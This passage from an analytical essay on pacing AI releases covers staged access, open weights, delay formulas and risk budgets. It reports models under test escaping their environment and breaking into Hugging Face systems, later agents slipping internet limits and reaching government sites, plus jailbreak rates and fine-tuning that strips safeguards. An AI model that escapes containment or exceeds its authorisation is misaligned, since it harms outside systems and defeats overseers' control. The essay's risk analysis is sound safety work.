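OpenAI's more modest aim for this part of the preview was to learn whether legitimate users could do normal work despite the safeguards, and whether the safeguards limited misuse. Twenty approved companies can answer the first question. For the second, OpenAI relied more on deliberate attacks, including a search for jailbreaks that would work across many prompts. That search used over 700,000 hours of graphics processor time, measured in the equivalent of one older type of chip. OpenAI also hired outside testers and kept them working through the preview.

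The government's own purpose was to have intelligence agencies identify threats before hostile governments and criminals got access, according to Kundu (2026) in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*. Experts looking for a particular danger may find it in days, so 13 days could be enough for this, though it was far too short to measure rare harms in ordinary use.

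Kundu also notes that nobody outside the process knew what made a company eligible. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported the testing but objected to the government choosing his customers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT-5.6 as US seeks early access*. His objection has some merit. Officials who don't earn money from a launch may be more willing to delay it, but if they choose the users by unpublished criteria, nobody can tell whether those users are the best placed to find faults. A government could decide when access widens and leave the choice of users to a published rule or a lottery.

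OpenAI staged the release of its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, partly by function. In August 2026 the company concluded that it could not rule out that the model's hacking ability was Critical, the level above High in its safety framework. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) sets out plans for tests with government agencies and AI safety organisations. By 1 September OpenAI believed that Astra had reached the Critical level. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

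According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company had already delayed parts of the model's development and release. It planned to make the model widely available with its strongest cyber functions blocked. A small group of testers would get these functions first, and more defenders would get them later through an access programme called Daybreak Blue.

This arrangement lets ordinary users reveal ordinary faults while a few people test the most dangerous functions. But they all use the same underlying model, which still has the blocked functions, so the limits on access depend on how well the safeguards work. An outsider who steals an account or finds a new jailbreak might already be able to use Astra's cyber functions.

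OpenAI published some evidence about these safeguards, all from tests of its own:

| OpenAI's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden hacking requests refused, when the tester uses a jailbreak | 59% | 91.5% |
| Attempts to break into surrounding systems instead of solving the set task | 56% of tests | None |

The first row shows a large improvement, but 8.5% of requests still get past the model's own refusals. If ten different jailbreaks each had an independent 8.5% chance of working, there would be about a 59% chance that at least one worked. OpenAI also uses filters and account monitoring, which could stop some of these attempts, and repeated failures might expose the attacker.

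The zero in the second row is hard to interpret without the number of trials. Zero in 100 trials would allow a true rate of up to 3%, and zero in 1,000 up to 0.3%. OpenAI ran these tests in a simulation where its safeguards could not intervene, so the results are a useful check on the model itself but don't measure how it behaves for ordinary customers.

Another of OpenAI's tests shows why a gate needs fresh questions. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of this material in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. A developer that uses a test as a gate should keep it out of the training data or replace it before each decision.

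Limiting access also had a drawback. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI acknowledged its limits would prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to repair their systems. This is the reverse of the defenders-first argument, in which early access to A reduces later risks. OpenAI announced the order in which people would get the advanced functions, but gave no measured result that would trigger the move from testers to Daybreak Blue.

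Outsiders usually have little information for judging whether a stage went well. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, though part of the difference may come from new criteria and newly included companies. Use and impact after release were among the subjects companies disclosed least about. A developer that publishes neither the limit nor the count can't expect the public to trust the gate. Publishing both would take little work and would make it harder for the developer to change the limit after seeing the results.

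### Open weights

Staging works differently for C because the developer loses control at the last step. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, illustrate this with two OpenAI models. After an update in April 2025, outsiders found that GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to the previous version. OpenAI could not do this with gpt-oss-120b because it has published the model's weights. People were downloading that model more than 3 million times a month, and there is no reliable way to stop them from using or sharing their copies.

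Before publishing C, a developer can run it on its own servers, first for vetted researchers and then for the public, and watch how people use it. The developer can also let users fine-tune the hosted model, which means training it further on their own examples. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer offering this as a stage before publication would not want to restrict the training examples, because it wants to see realistic misuse. Without restrictions, people with bad intentions would have little reason to disguise what they were doing.

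Other intermediate steps are less practical. The developer could keep some of the model's layers on its own servers and publish the rest, but this makes the model slower, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers. It could tie the model to particular secure chips, but many users don't have them. It could also encrypt the weights before publishing them and keep control of the only way to prepare inputs for them, but existing methods for this handle models with tens of millions of parameters, thousands of times fewer than the largest open models.

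Whichever steps it chooses, the developer has to test both C as planned and the modified versions people could make from it. Users can delete C's filter and remove its trained refusals by fine-tuning. According to Casper and colleagues, the best protections against this withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning when other researchers attack them. Even if a model resists thousands of steps, an attacker might need only minutes and tens of dollars to break its protections. At the time of writing, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such tests before release.

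One of the more durable protections is to remove dangerous material from the data before training, so that an attacker has less knowledge to recover. Casper and colleagues report good results for some biological dangers, but say it is unclear how well this works when the same knowledge serves both attack and defence, as in cybersecurity. Removing the material also doesn't prevent a model from using dangerous information that somebody gives it later.

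Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer should set a lower threshold for treating an ability as dangerous in an open-weight model than in a hosted one, because more people can use the open-weight model and nobody can screen them. Ordinary users don't need the skill to remove safeguards themselves, because one professional team can remove them and publish the altered model.

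The framework sorts models into three zones. A developer can publish green models fully if altered versions would also be acceptable. For yellow models, the developer offers limited access, such as hosting or controlled downloads, while it decides whether to publish the weights. Red models stay unpublished until a new evaluation. The order of questions is useful, but the boundaries depend on a broad judgement about the model, its likely users and how well society could cope, so two careful developers could put the same model in different zones.

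A hosted stage is most useful when the developer can still cancel publication because of what it finds. In the earlier hidden-skill example, C had a 10% chance of containing a dangerous skill, with a 21% risk of catastrophe if it did and 1% if it did not. Suppose the developer first hosts C for three months, which adds a 0.1% risk, and has a 60% chance of finding the skill if it is there.

| What the developer does | Total risk from C |
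|---|---|
| Publishes at once | 3% |
| Hosts C first, cancels publication if it finds the skill | 1.84% |
| Hosts C first, publishes on a fixed date whatever it finds | 3.1% |

The preview cuts the risk by more than a third if its findings can stop publication, and slightly raises it if they can't. Discovering the skill a week after publication would help people prepare, but it wouldn't recall the copies already distributed.

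### The GLM-5.3 release

The Chinese developer Z.ai announced its open-weight model GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights because the model had become very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the delay was to last two weeks, while Z.ai tested and strengthened its safeguards and selected security partners used the model in controlled environments. Z.ai released the weights on 28 August, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026).

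Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a safety organisation, told Reuters that to the best of his knowledge no Chinese lab had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying the release of weights, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Concordia wrote the three-zone framework with Z.ai, so neither Concordia nor the framework provides an independent assessment of the release.

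Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as an example of good staging. They say that vetted partners evaluated the model first, broader access followed, and Z.ai published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. But Z.ai had announced the length of the delay at the start, so it is hard to tell whether the evaluations could have stopped publication. Z.ai could have settled this by naming a result that would have kept the weights private.

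Two weeks also gave defenders little time to act. Z.ai said its models had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, and Anthropic's programme had already shown that volunteers patch such flaws slowly. The partners could help Z.ai improve the model's refusals in that time, but anyone with the weights can try to remove the refusals.

It is harder to say how much danger the release added. On CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, gives the model 84.5, slightly above Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model did much worse than both at turning flaws into working attacks, although it more than doubled its predecessor's score. All of these figures come from Z.ai. They also don't account for the filters and account checks on the American models. An attacker who couldn't get past those safeguards might gain a lot from a slightly weaker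 model without them.

Open weights help defenders for the same reason. Axios reports that Hugging Face used an earlier Z.ai model to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's models, after safeguards had stopped American models from helping. A developer considering C should count this benefit and ask whether vetted access to a hosted model could provide most of it.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary limits with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which still require organisations to register for access to their models most capable of exploiting flaws. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model after publication. By 6 September, nine days after the weights appeared, the model's Hugging Face page showed 410,074 downloads, 37 compressed versions and three versions that other people had fine-tuned. There are fewer users than downloads,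 since one organisation may download a model many times. Even a compressed version needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory, which limits who can run it, but a criminal group could rent suitable machines.

Z.ai's licence still requires some large hosting companies to pass a Z.ai safety review, according to ilSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026). This will not stop anyone willing to break the licence, but it could keep the easiest forms of access under some control, because most ordinary users would rather pay a hosting company than run such a large model themselves.

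Tse and colleagues say that if new evidence moves a published model into the red zone, the wider ecosystem has to respond. For C, that could mean warning likely targets, paying for urgent repairs, and asking hosting sites to remove altered versions. The developer can prepare all of this before publication, while it can still keep the weights private if the preparations prove inadequate.

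## Delaying a release and using it internally meanwhile

If the preparations for a release are inadequate, the developer can keep the model private while it improves them. The extra time can let the developer build better safeguards, defenders make more repairs and outsiders run more tests. During the delay, however, thieves can still steal the model's weights, and employees who use the model can cause accidents. Rivals may release models of their own, people go without the benefits, and the public faces a larger jump in ability when the model is finally released.

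### How long to wait

Suppose a release would carry risk p today, and safety work removes a constant share of the remaining risk each month. After T months the release risk is p × e^(−kT), where k measures how quickly the work reduces it. Waiting adds a risk of h per month. When the risks are small, the total is close to their sum:

total risk = p × e^(−kT) + h × T

Staff tend to fix the easiest faults first, so later months of work remove less risk than earlier ones, while h stays the same. The developer should stop waiting when a further month would add as much risk as it removes, which happens when k × p × e^(−kT) = h. Solving for T gives:

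best delay = (1/k) × ln(kp/h)

If kp is no larger than h, the result is zero or negative, and the developer should release at once.

For B, p is 2%. If k is 0.2, so that each month of work removes about 18% of the remaining risk, and h is 0.1%, the best delay is 5 × ln 4, or about 6.9 months. These numbers are illustrative.

| Delay | Release risk | Risk from waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0% | 2% |
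| 3 months | 1.10% | 0.3% | 1.40% |
| 6.9 months | 0.50% | 0.69% | 1.19% |
| 12 months | 0.18% | 1.2% | 1.38% |
| 24 months | 0.02% | 2.4% | 2.42% |

The exact release date matters little, since the total risk would be about 1.24% with a five-month delay and 1.23% with a nine-month delay. But if h were 0.4%, the first month of delay would add 0.4 points of risk and remove only 0.36, so the developer would gain nothing by waiting.

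B still runs for 24 months whenever it begins, so a delay lengthens the time the company has to keep it secure. Waiting would look better if the retirement date were fixed.

The formula also assumes that enough work could remove all of B's risk. If half the risk would remain whatever the safeguards, the best delay is only 3.5 months, and the total falls only to 1.85%.

Lost benefits are also a reason to shorten the delay, a strong one when the possible harm is moderate but a weak one when it is irrecoverable. Suppose B's 30 units of benefit arrive evenly over its 24 months, and each month of delay permanently loses 1.25 of them. If a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm, the best delay falls from 6.9 months to 2.9, but if it would do 100,000 units, the best delay stays at 6.9 months.

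*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, a 2022 course project, applies similar reasoning to when humanity should build superintelligence. It starts from a 50% risk and a guess that each year of research removes about one percentage point, then compares this reduction with the dangers that accumulate in the meantime. A steady fall like this leads to a different kind of answer. If B's risk fell by 0.2 points every month, the developer should wait ten months, until none was left, at a total risk of 1%. If it fell more slowly than h rose, the developer shouldn't wait at all.

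### Inputs nobody can measure

No developer knows p well, and k and h are even harder to estimate. OpenAI's jailbreak tests show why k is uncertain. In the two months or so between the public releases of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the share of forbidden requests that got past the model's own refusals fell from 41% to 8.5%. If B's risk fell in proportion to that share, k would be about 0.8. But with ten independent tries, an attacker's chance of success fell only from 99.5% to 59%, which gives a k of about 0.26. With fifty tries, the attacker would almost certainly succeed against either model, and k would be close to zero. The right figure depends on how persistent attackers are, which OpenAI's tests can't measure.

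Executives' forecasts don't settle this either. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that an extra year or two of work on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend) "could greatly reduce the risk". If "greatly" means by 90% over 18 months, then k is about 0.13, and a six-week delay would remove about 16% of the risk. If it means by half over the same period, the delay would remove about 5%.

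A clean record is almost useless for estimating h. The formula for safe releases implies that a developer would need about 62 years without a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence that h was below 0.4% a month, the level at which B gains nothing from waiting. Smaller incidents are common enough to count, but nobody knows how many to expect for each irrecoverable one.

Misjudging h in either direction raises the total risk. If the developer waits 6.9 months because it believes h is 0.1%, and the true figure is 0.4%, the total risk is 3.27%, compared with 2% if it had released at once. If it makes the opposite mistake and releases at once, the total risk is 2%, when waiting would have reduced it to 1.19%. The developer has some control over h, though, because much of the danger of waiting depends on what its own staff do with the model.

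### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks got out of their test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI announced the breach on 21 July, about a week after Hugging Face had detected it, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The Bulgarian newspaper Стандарт's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара* reports that the main model involved was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

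The harm was recoverable, but withholding that model from the public would not have prevented it, because nobody outside OpenAI needed access to the model for it to reach another company's systems.

The safeguards inside a company can also be weaker than the ones its customers get. OpenAI says that, judging by later tests, the protections on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on the internal work it considered riskiest, and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools.

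The developer should therefore count internal deployment as a separate source of risk. The table below compares three ways to wait before releasing B. Its figures are based on an assumed theft risk of 0.05% a month, plus 0.35% for full use by the company's staff or 0.05% for use by safety staff and testers alone.

| Who uses B during the delay | h | k | Best delay | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
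| All staff | 0.4% | 0.2 | None | 2% |
| Safety staff and testers | 0.1% | 0.2 | 6.9 months | 1.19% |
| Nobody | 0.05% | 0.05 | 13.9 months | 1.69% |

Letting everybody at the company use the model cancels the benefit of delaying its release. Giving nobody access is better, but it slows safety work because researchers can't study the model they are trying to make safe. The developer does best by limiting access to the people whose work reduces the risk.

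### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI first responded to the incident by stopping its most advanced models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining work case by case.

On 18 August the company announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. This method trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. The company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Part of the reason was its concern about Astra's hacking ability.

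OpenAI used the time to isolate its research systems and extend its monitoring. Under the new rules, staff are expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it is false. The company estimated that this monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covers. That is a substantial amount, so a developer might be tempted to monitor internal work less closely than a public product.

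The August work did not end the problem, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again in September. 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on TechCrunch, says the pause followed several incidents. In one, an agent found a gap in OpenAI's limits on internet access and reached public chatbot services, which exposed users' images. Others involved unauthorised access to government websites. These incidents happened even though OpenAI had spent part of the summer trying to prevent this kind of escape, so a developer should be slow to assume a high k for containment.

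In late September, OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its newly released flagship. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company as saying the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what work it had done. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. By then it had cut off its most capable systems' internet access and resumed training them.

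The two announcements were about 50 days apart. With B's numbers, a delay of that length would lower the total risk from 2% to 1.6%. But a model that exceeds its authority also endangers the company that keeps it, so withholding the model protects people fully only if the company also restricts what its own staff can do with it.

### Anthropic's measures of November 2026

Anthropic's delays went further into the development process. On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called for laws to slow frontier AI, and he also announced steps at his own company. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports these four:

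| Measure | What it holds back | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the next model's pretraining, the first stage of training, from November to January | The new model itself | Incidents with existing models and smaller research projects |
| Pausing general release of new frontier models | Misuse by the public | Theft, and incidents inside the company |
| Pushing back full internal deployment of one model | Wider use by staff | Theft, and incidents among those who already have access |
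| Waiting 14 days before a new frontier model works on its successors | The model's influence on the next generation | Incidents during other permitted uses |

Amodei said that neither a safety incident nor a credible concern about one prompted the pretraining delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the release pause will last until the company's systems for detecting and preventing misuse meet a higher standard. The pause began recently, and Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* notes that Anthropic had announced two new models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November.

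Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security and was moving more than 100 others. It had also built restricted computing clusters to make its model weights harder to steal, and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. We can't tell from that count how much less likely a theft has become, because one remaining flaw may be enough.

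The 14-day wait addresses the use of AI to build better AI. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) describes a review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers thought AI assistance explained much of the increase. If a new model has a hidden fault, it could pass that fault to its successors through the code and training methods it helps produce, so several releases could have problems with the same cause.

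Anthropic's wait allows time to find such faults, and safety work can begin as soon as the company approves a model for internal use. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a government agency could extend. If testing had the same chance of finding a particular fault each day, and a 60% chance of finding it within 60 days, it would have only a 19% chance of finding it within 14 days and a 75% chance within 90 days.

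Critics have focused on how short the wait is. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the offer inadequate and assumes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from dangerous levels of ability. Six 14-day waits would add at most 84 days.

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) uses a forecasting model to estimate how long each measure would delay two milestones. The estimates are medians with wide uncertainty.

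| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60-to-90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Lifland estimates that the six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although he thinks this is slightly too low. Most of the progress continues during the delay because Anthropic's other research does. But the six weeks were mainly meant for securing the weights and improving alignment before the next model exists, and a forecast of when capabilities arrive doesn't measure progress on either.

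### Whether withholding leads to larger jumps

The best-known case against long delays is OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), which argued that a gradual transition to AI systems smarter than humans would be better than a sudden one. Releasing a series of steadily more powerful models would give people, governments and institutions time to understand them, adapt the economy and write regulations while the stakes were fairly low. It would also let developers learn from less powerful systems instead of having only one chance to get a dangerous one right.

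If a developer stops releasing models but keeps improving them, the gap between its internal and public models grows. Business Today, citing an Axios report, says the unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic are far more capable than their public ones.

OpenAI has published one measure of the gap, perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text (lower is better). *ChatGPT四周年，奥特曼急踩超级智能刹车* (凤凰网, 2026) gives the scores as 0.91 for GPT-4 in 2023, 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.73 for an unreleased model. The total fall between 2022 and the end of 2025 was less than 0.10, and the fall during 2026 was larger. A company that released nothing in 2026 would therefore have held back a bigger improvement than all those from 2022 to the end of 2025 combined.

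The 0.03 gap between the public and unreleased models is much smaller, equal to at most about two months of progress at the average pace for 2026. Perplexity may understate the gap, because it doesn't fully capture gains from step-by-step reasoning, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges. Outsiders also can't check the scores, because OpenAI calculates them on its own private code.

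How much a larger step matters depends on how risk grows with the step's size. Suppose each normal step carries a 2% risk. If risk is proportional to size, a double step carries a 4% risk, almost the same as the combined 3.96% from two normal steps. If risk grows with the square of the size, the double step carries an 8% risk. Nobody has measured which is closer to the truth. The second case is plausible where people need time to adapt, as when banks have to repair their software before criminals get a better hacking tool.

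The argument against delay is weaker when the delay also slows development. Postponing pretraining holds back both the private model and the public one, so the gap between them need not grow. A developer can also let governments, testers and defenders use a model before everyone else, which gives some of the people who need to adapt an early start.

A developer also learns less from gradual release than OpenAI suggests when the danger arises inside the company. OpenAI had been releasing models to the public for years before the Hugging Face incident, and those releases did not reveal the weakness in its internal testing. Frequent releases may speed up development as well. Amodei, who defends Anthropic's place at the front of the field, concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

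### The competitive objection

Developers often object that they can't hold back while others continue. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* reports that Anthropic argued in February 2026, when it withdrew an earlier pledge to pause, that the world becomes less safe if one lab stops while its rivals race on. The objection is strongest when a less careful rival is close behind and would use the delay to take the lead. It overlaps with the claim that rivals would impose the same risk anyway, but it concerns who leads the field and how carefully they behave.

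The strength of this objection depends on the length of the delay. Amodei says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up about 12% to 23% of the lead over China, but a company could lose first place in the United States. If Lifland is right that the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only a few days, Anthropic should also lose little of its technical lead. A critic can't easily argue both that this delay is too short to slow progress and that it is long enough to lose the race.

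The companies' conduct so far gives the objection mixed support. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Three months later Anthropic announced delays of its own, and its shares closed almost 16% higher that day. One day's trading is weak evidence of how delays affect a company in the long term. OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost".

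OpenAI proposes that every company follow the same rules. In *People must remain in control of the future*, also published on 30 November, OpenAI complains that it has to make important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs apply comparable standards. It proposes that any developer should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing certain capability levels. In June, OpenAI's leaders had also called for an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*.

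Shared rules would resolve the objection if they covered every serious competitor and somebody enforced them. Until then, each company has to decide for itself what to do. Amodei favors slowing down without stopping, because he thinks a halt is neither feasible nor desirable while authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing the lead. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi thinks the lead over China leaves more room for caution than Amodei allows. He asks whether Amodei would support a pause that included everyone, which would show how much of Amodei's opposition to a pause rests on competition.

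Competition also affects which kind of delay a company chooses. A company that postpones a release while its staff keep using the model loses some sales but protects its position in research. This is therefore the easiest delay for a company worried about competitors to accept, even though it leaves the risks of internal use in place and widens the gap between the models its staff use and those available to the public. Amodei's proposed law would require a risk assessment before internal deployment as well as before release, and would let the government block either one. Lifland supports that power but expects disputes over its use, because nobody can yet assess these risks reliably. A developer can adopt the same rule before any law requires it, by assessing the risks before its own staff start using a model and giving somebody outside the research team the authority to block that use.

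## Setting a limit on total risk and dividing it

Whoever has the authority to block a release, or wider use of a model inside the company, needs to know how much risk the company has already taken on. Checking each release separately doesn't show this.

### Limits on each release

Suppose the developer approves any release with a risk of 1% or less. Ten independent releases at that limit carry the 9.6% total risk found earlier. To keep the total at 1%, each could carry only about 0.1%. The developer therefore can't tell much about the total risk from a per-release limit without also knowing how many releases there will be.

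It also can't account for how releases affect each other. The table compares a limit of 3% on each release with a limit of 4% on the total. The "full effect" of A means defenders use A to cut the other two risks to 1.2% and 2%, as in the earlier example.

| Plan | Total risk | 3% for each release | 4% in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C, with no effect on each other | 5.42% | Passes | Fails |
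| A first with full effect, B withdrawn before C | 3.66% | Passes | Passes |
| A first with full effect, B and C overlap | 4.62% | Passes | Fails |
| A first with 12.4% of the effect | 5.20% | Passes | Fails |
| A and B only | 2.49% | Passes | Passes |

All five plans meet the limit on each release, although the most dangerous plan carries more than twice the risk of the safest. The limit on total risk gives the developer a reason to release A first, withdraw B before publishing C, and check that defenders have made the repairs. The three releases together stay under 4% only if A achieves at least 81% of the hoped-for reductions.

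A limit on each release can't be the only check, but it is still useful as a first one because it stops one product from using the whole allowance.

### Splitting a launch

A limit on each release is also easy to get around. B's 2% risk exceeds a 1% limit, but if the developer launches B in three regions and counts each launch as a separate release, each has a risk of about 0.67% and passes, while the total is still 2%. The developer may not be trying to evade the limit, since a cautious staged launch would look much the same. The stages of one release should therefore share one risk allowance.

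Philosophers know this problem from a case in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Smith and Jackson, 2006), which uses it to argue against theories that forbid certain acts whatever the consequences. *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* (Tarsney, 2018) restates the case. Two skiers are heading down a mountain on separate paths, and each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people. You can save each group only by shooting the skier who endangers it. Your moral theory tells you to kill people who deliberately attack others, but absolutely forbids killing anyone who endangers them innocently. You don't know whether either skier realises what he is doing.

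A theory like this could set a threshold, a chance of innocence above which you must not shoot. Suppose the threshold is 10%, and each skier has an independent 8% chance of being innocent. Taken individually, you ought to shoot each skier. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 15.4%, so it seems you ought not to shoot both. If you could kill both with one bullet, the theory would apparently forbid that shot while requiring two separate shots with the same result. A 1% limit on each release has the same defect, because it blocks B as one launch but allows it as three separate ones.

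Tarsney replies that the threshold applies to each choice separately, not to the combination. A single bullet that kills both skiers still counts as two choices, provided you could have shot either alone. If you could only shoot both or neither, the threshold would apply to the pair and forbid the shot. He admits this difference is very counterintuitive.

This would be a bad rule for a developer. B's three regional openings would count as three choices even if they happened on the same day, because the company could have opened one region without the others. Most launches can be divided somehow, so almost any risk could pass. But Tarsney is defending a theory of right and wrong, not designing a safety limit. His argument relies on the idea that such theories forbid you to break a rule once even to stop yourself from breaking it five times later. A developer trying to avoid a catastrophe,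 by contrast, should accept a small risk now if it prevents a larger one later.

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) give another reply in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith*. They argue that a threshold can work if the rule against killing rests on what each individual is entitled to object to. On this view, the first skier can object to his own 8% chance of being killed while innocent, but not to the second skier's. Nobody faces the combined 15.4% risk, so shooting both does not cross the threshold.

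This reply works for releases that endanger different people. If each of B's three regional openings created a 0.67% chance of ruinous fraud for the people in that region, nobody would face more than 0.67%. The reply doesn't work for an irrecoverable catastrophe, which would harm people in all three regions whichever opening caused it. Each person therefore faces the full 2% and can object to it.

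Huemer (2010) points out in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* that a threshold for each individual still leads to the paradox if two acts endanger the same person. He allows that this may seem less troubling because such cases are rarer, but they are the normal case for the catastrophes that matter here.

Huemer also shows that a limit on individual risk can permit terrible acts. Suppose nobody may face more than a 10% chance of having their rights violated. A soldier has three ways to end a war, and each would save far more lives than it took. He could shoot one man who has a 10.1% chance of being a civilian. He could bomb a building with 500 people inside, with a 10% chance that all of them are civilians. Or he could fire a nuclear missile at one of ten cities, chosen at random, and kill a million civilians. The limit forbids only the shooting. A developer that limited only the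 risk to each person could likewise approve a release that was certain to ruin thousands, as long as nobody could tell in advance who they would be. It should also count the expected number of victims.

### Whether earlier releases should count

If the limit applies to the total, B may be acceptable in January and unacceptable in June because of what the company released in between. Huemer finds such a result implausible in criminal trials. One jury might be allowed to convict when it was 95% sure of guilt, while another had to be 99% sure because it had already convicted someone with a 4% chance of being innocent. If a country had to keep the chance of ever punishing an innocent person below a fixed threshold, it could hardly hold any trials.

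A developer could run into the same difficulty. If it made 1,000 small updates to its models, each with an independent 0.01% risk of irrecoverable catastrophe, the total risk would be 9.5%, and a 4% limit would stop it less than halfway through. Stopping trials for this reason would be absurd, because a legal system can survive some wrongful convictions and giving up trials would be worse. But humanity can't recover from extinction, so if the 0.01% is right, the developer should make fewer updates or make them safer.

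It is harder to decide whether a developer can reuse part of its allowance after a release ends safely. Reusing C's 3% would add to the developer's total risk over time, even if C's period of danger was fixed and has passed without a catastrophe, so that C no longer threatens anybody. A developer that uses up a new 4% allowance every year has a 33.5% chance of causing a catastrophe within ten years. To keep the risk for the whole decade to 4%, it can allow only about 0.41% a year.

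The developer should therefore fix the period its risk limit covers before the first release. If it renews the allowance after every safe year, the limit doesn't bound the total risk over the long run. Each renewal will look harmless, because the past risk is over and only the next year's risk remains.

Risks from internal use also count toward the limit. At the 0.4% a month assumed earlier for a model that all staff can use, internal use alone would take up nearly the whole 4% allowance in ten months. The total risk from the industry can also be much higher than one company's limit. If five developers each used a 4% allowance, and their risks were independent, the combined risk would be 18.5%.

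### Marginal risk and the rising baseline

The percentages for A, B and C are marginal risks, so they leave out danger that would exist anyway. The best argument for this measure is that a decision should depend on what it would change. In an earlier example, B was to replace an older public model that carries a 0.5% risk each month, or 11.3% over 24 months, compared with 2% for B. A rule that considered only B's own risk might block it and leave the more dangerous model in use.

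*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a related rule that some safety engineers use, called "globally at least equivalent". Under this rule, a risk may be acceptable if risk has fallen by at least as much somewhere else. A would satisfy the rule if its full effect appeared, because it would add 0.5 points and remove about 1.8 from the other two.

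A problem arises when each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose the developer publishes C and then improves it three times. The developer will publish any improvement that adds no more than 0.5% to the risk from the version already available.

| Release | Risk added to the previous version | Total since the start |
|---|---|---|
| C | 3% | 3% |
| Second version | 0.5% | 3.49% |
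| Third version | 0.5% | 3.97% |
| Fourth version | 0.5% | 4.45% |

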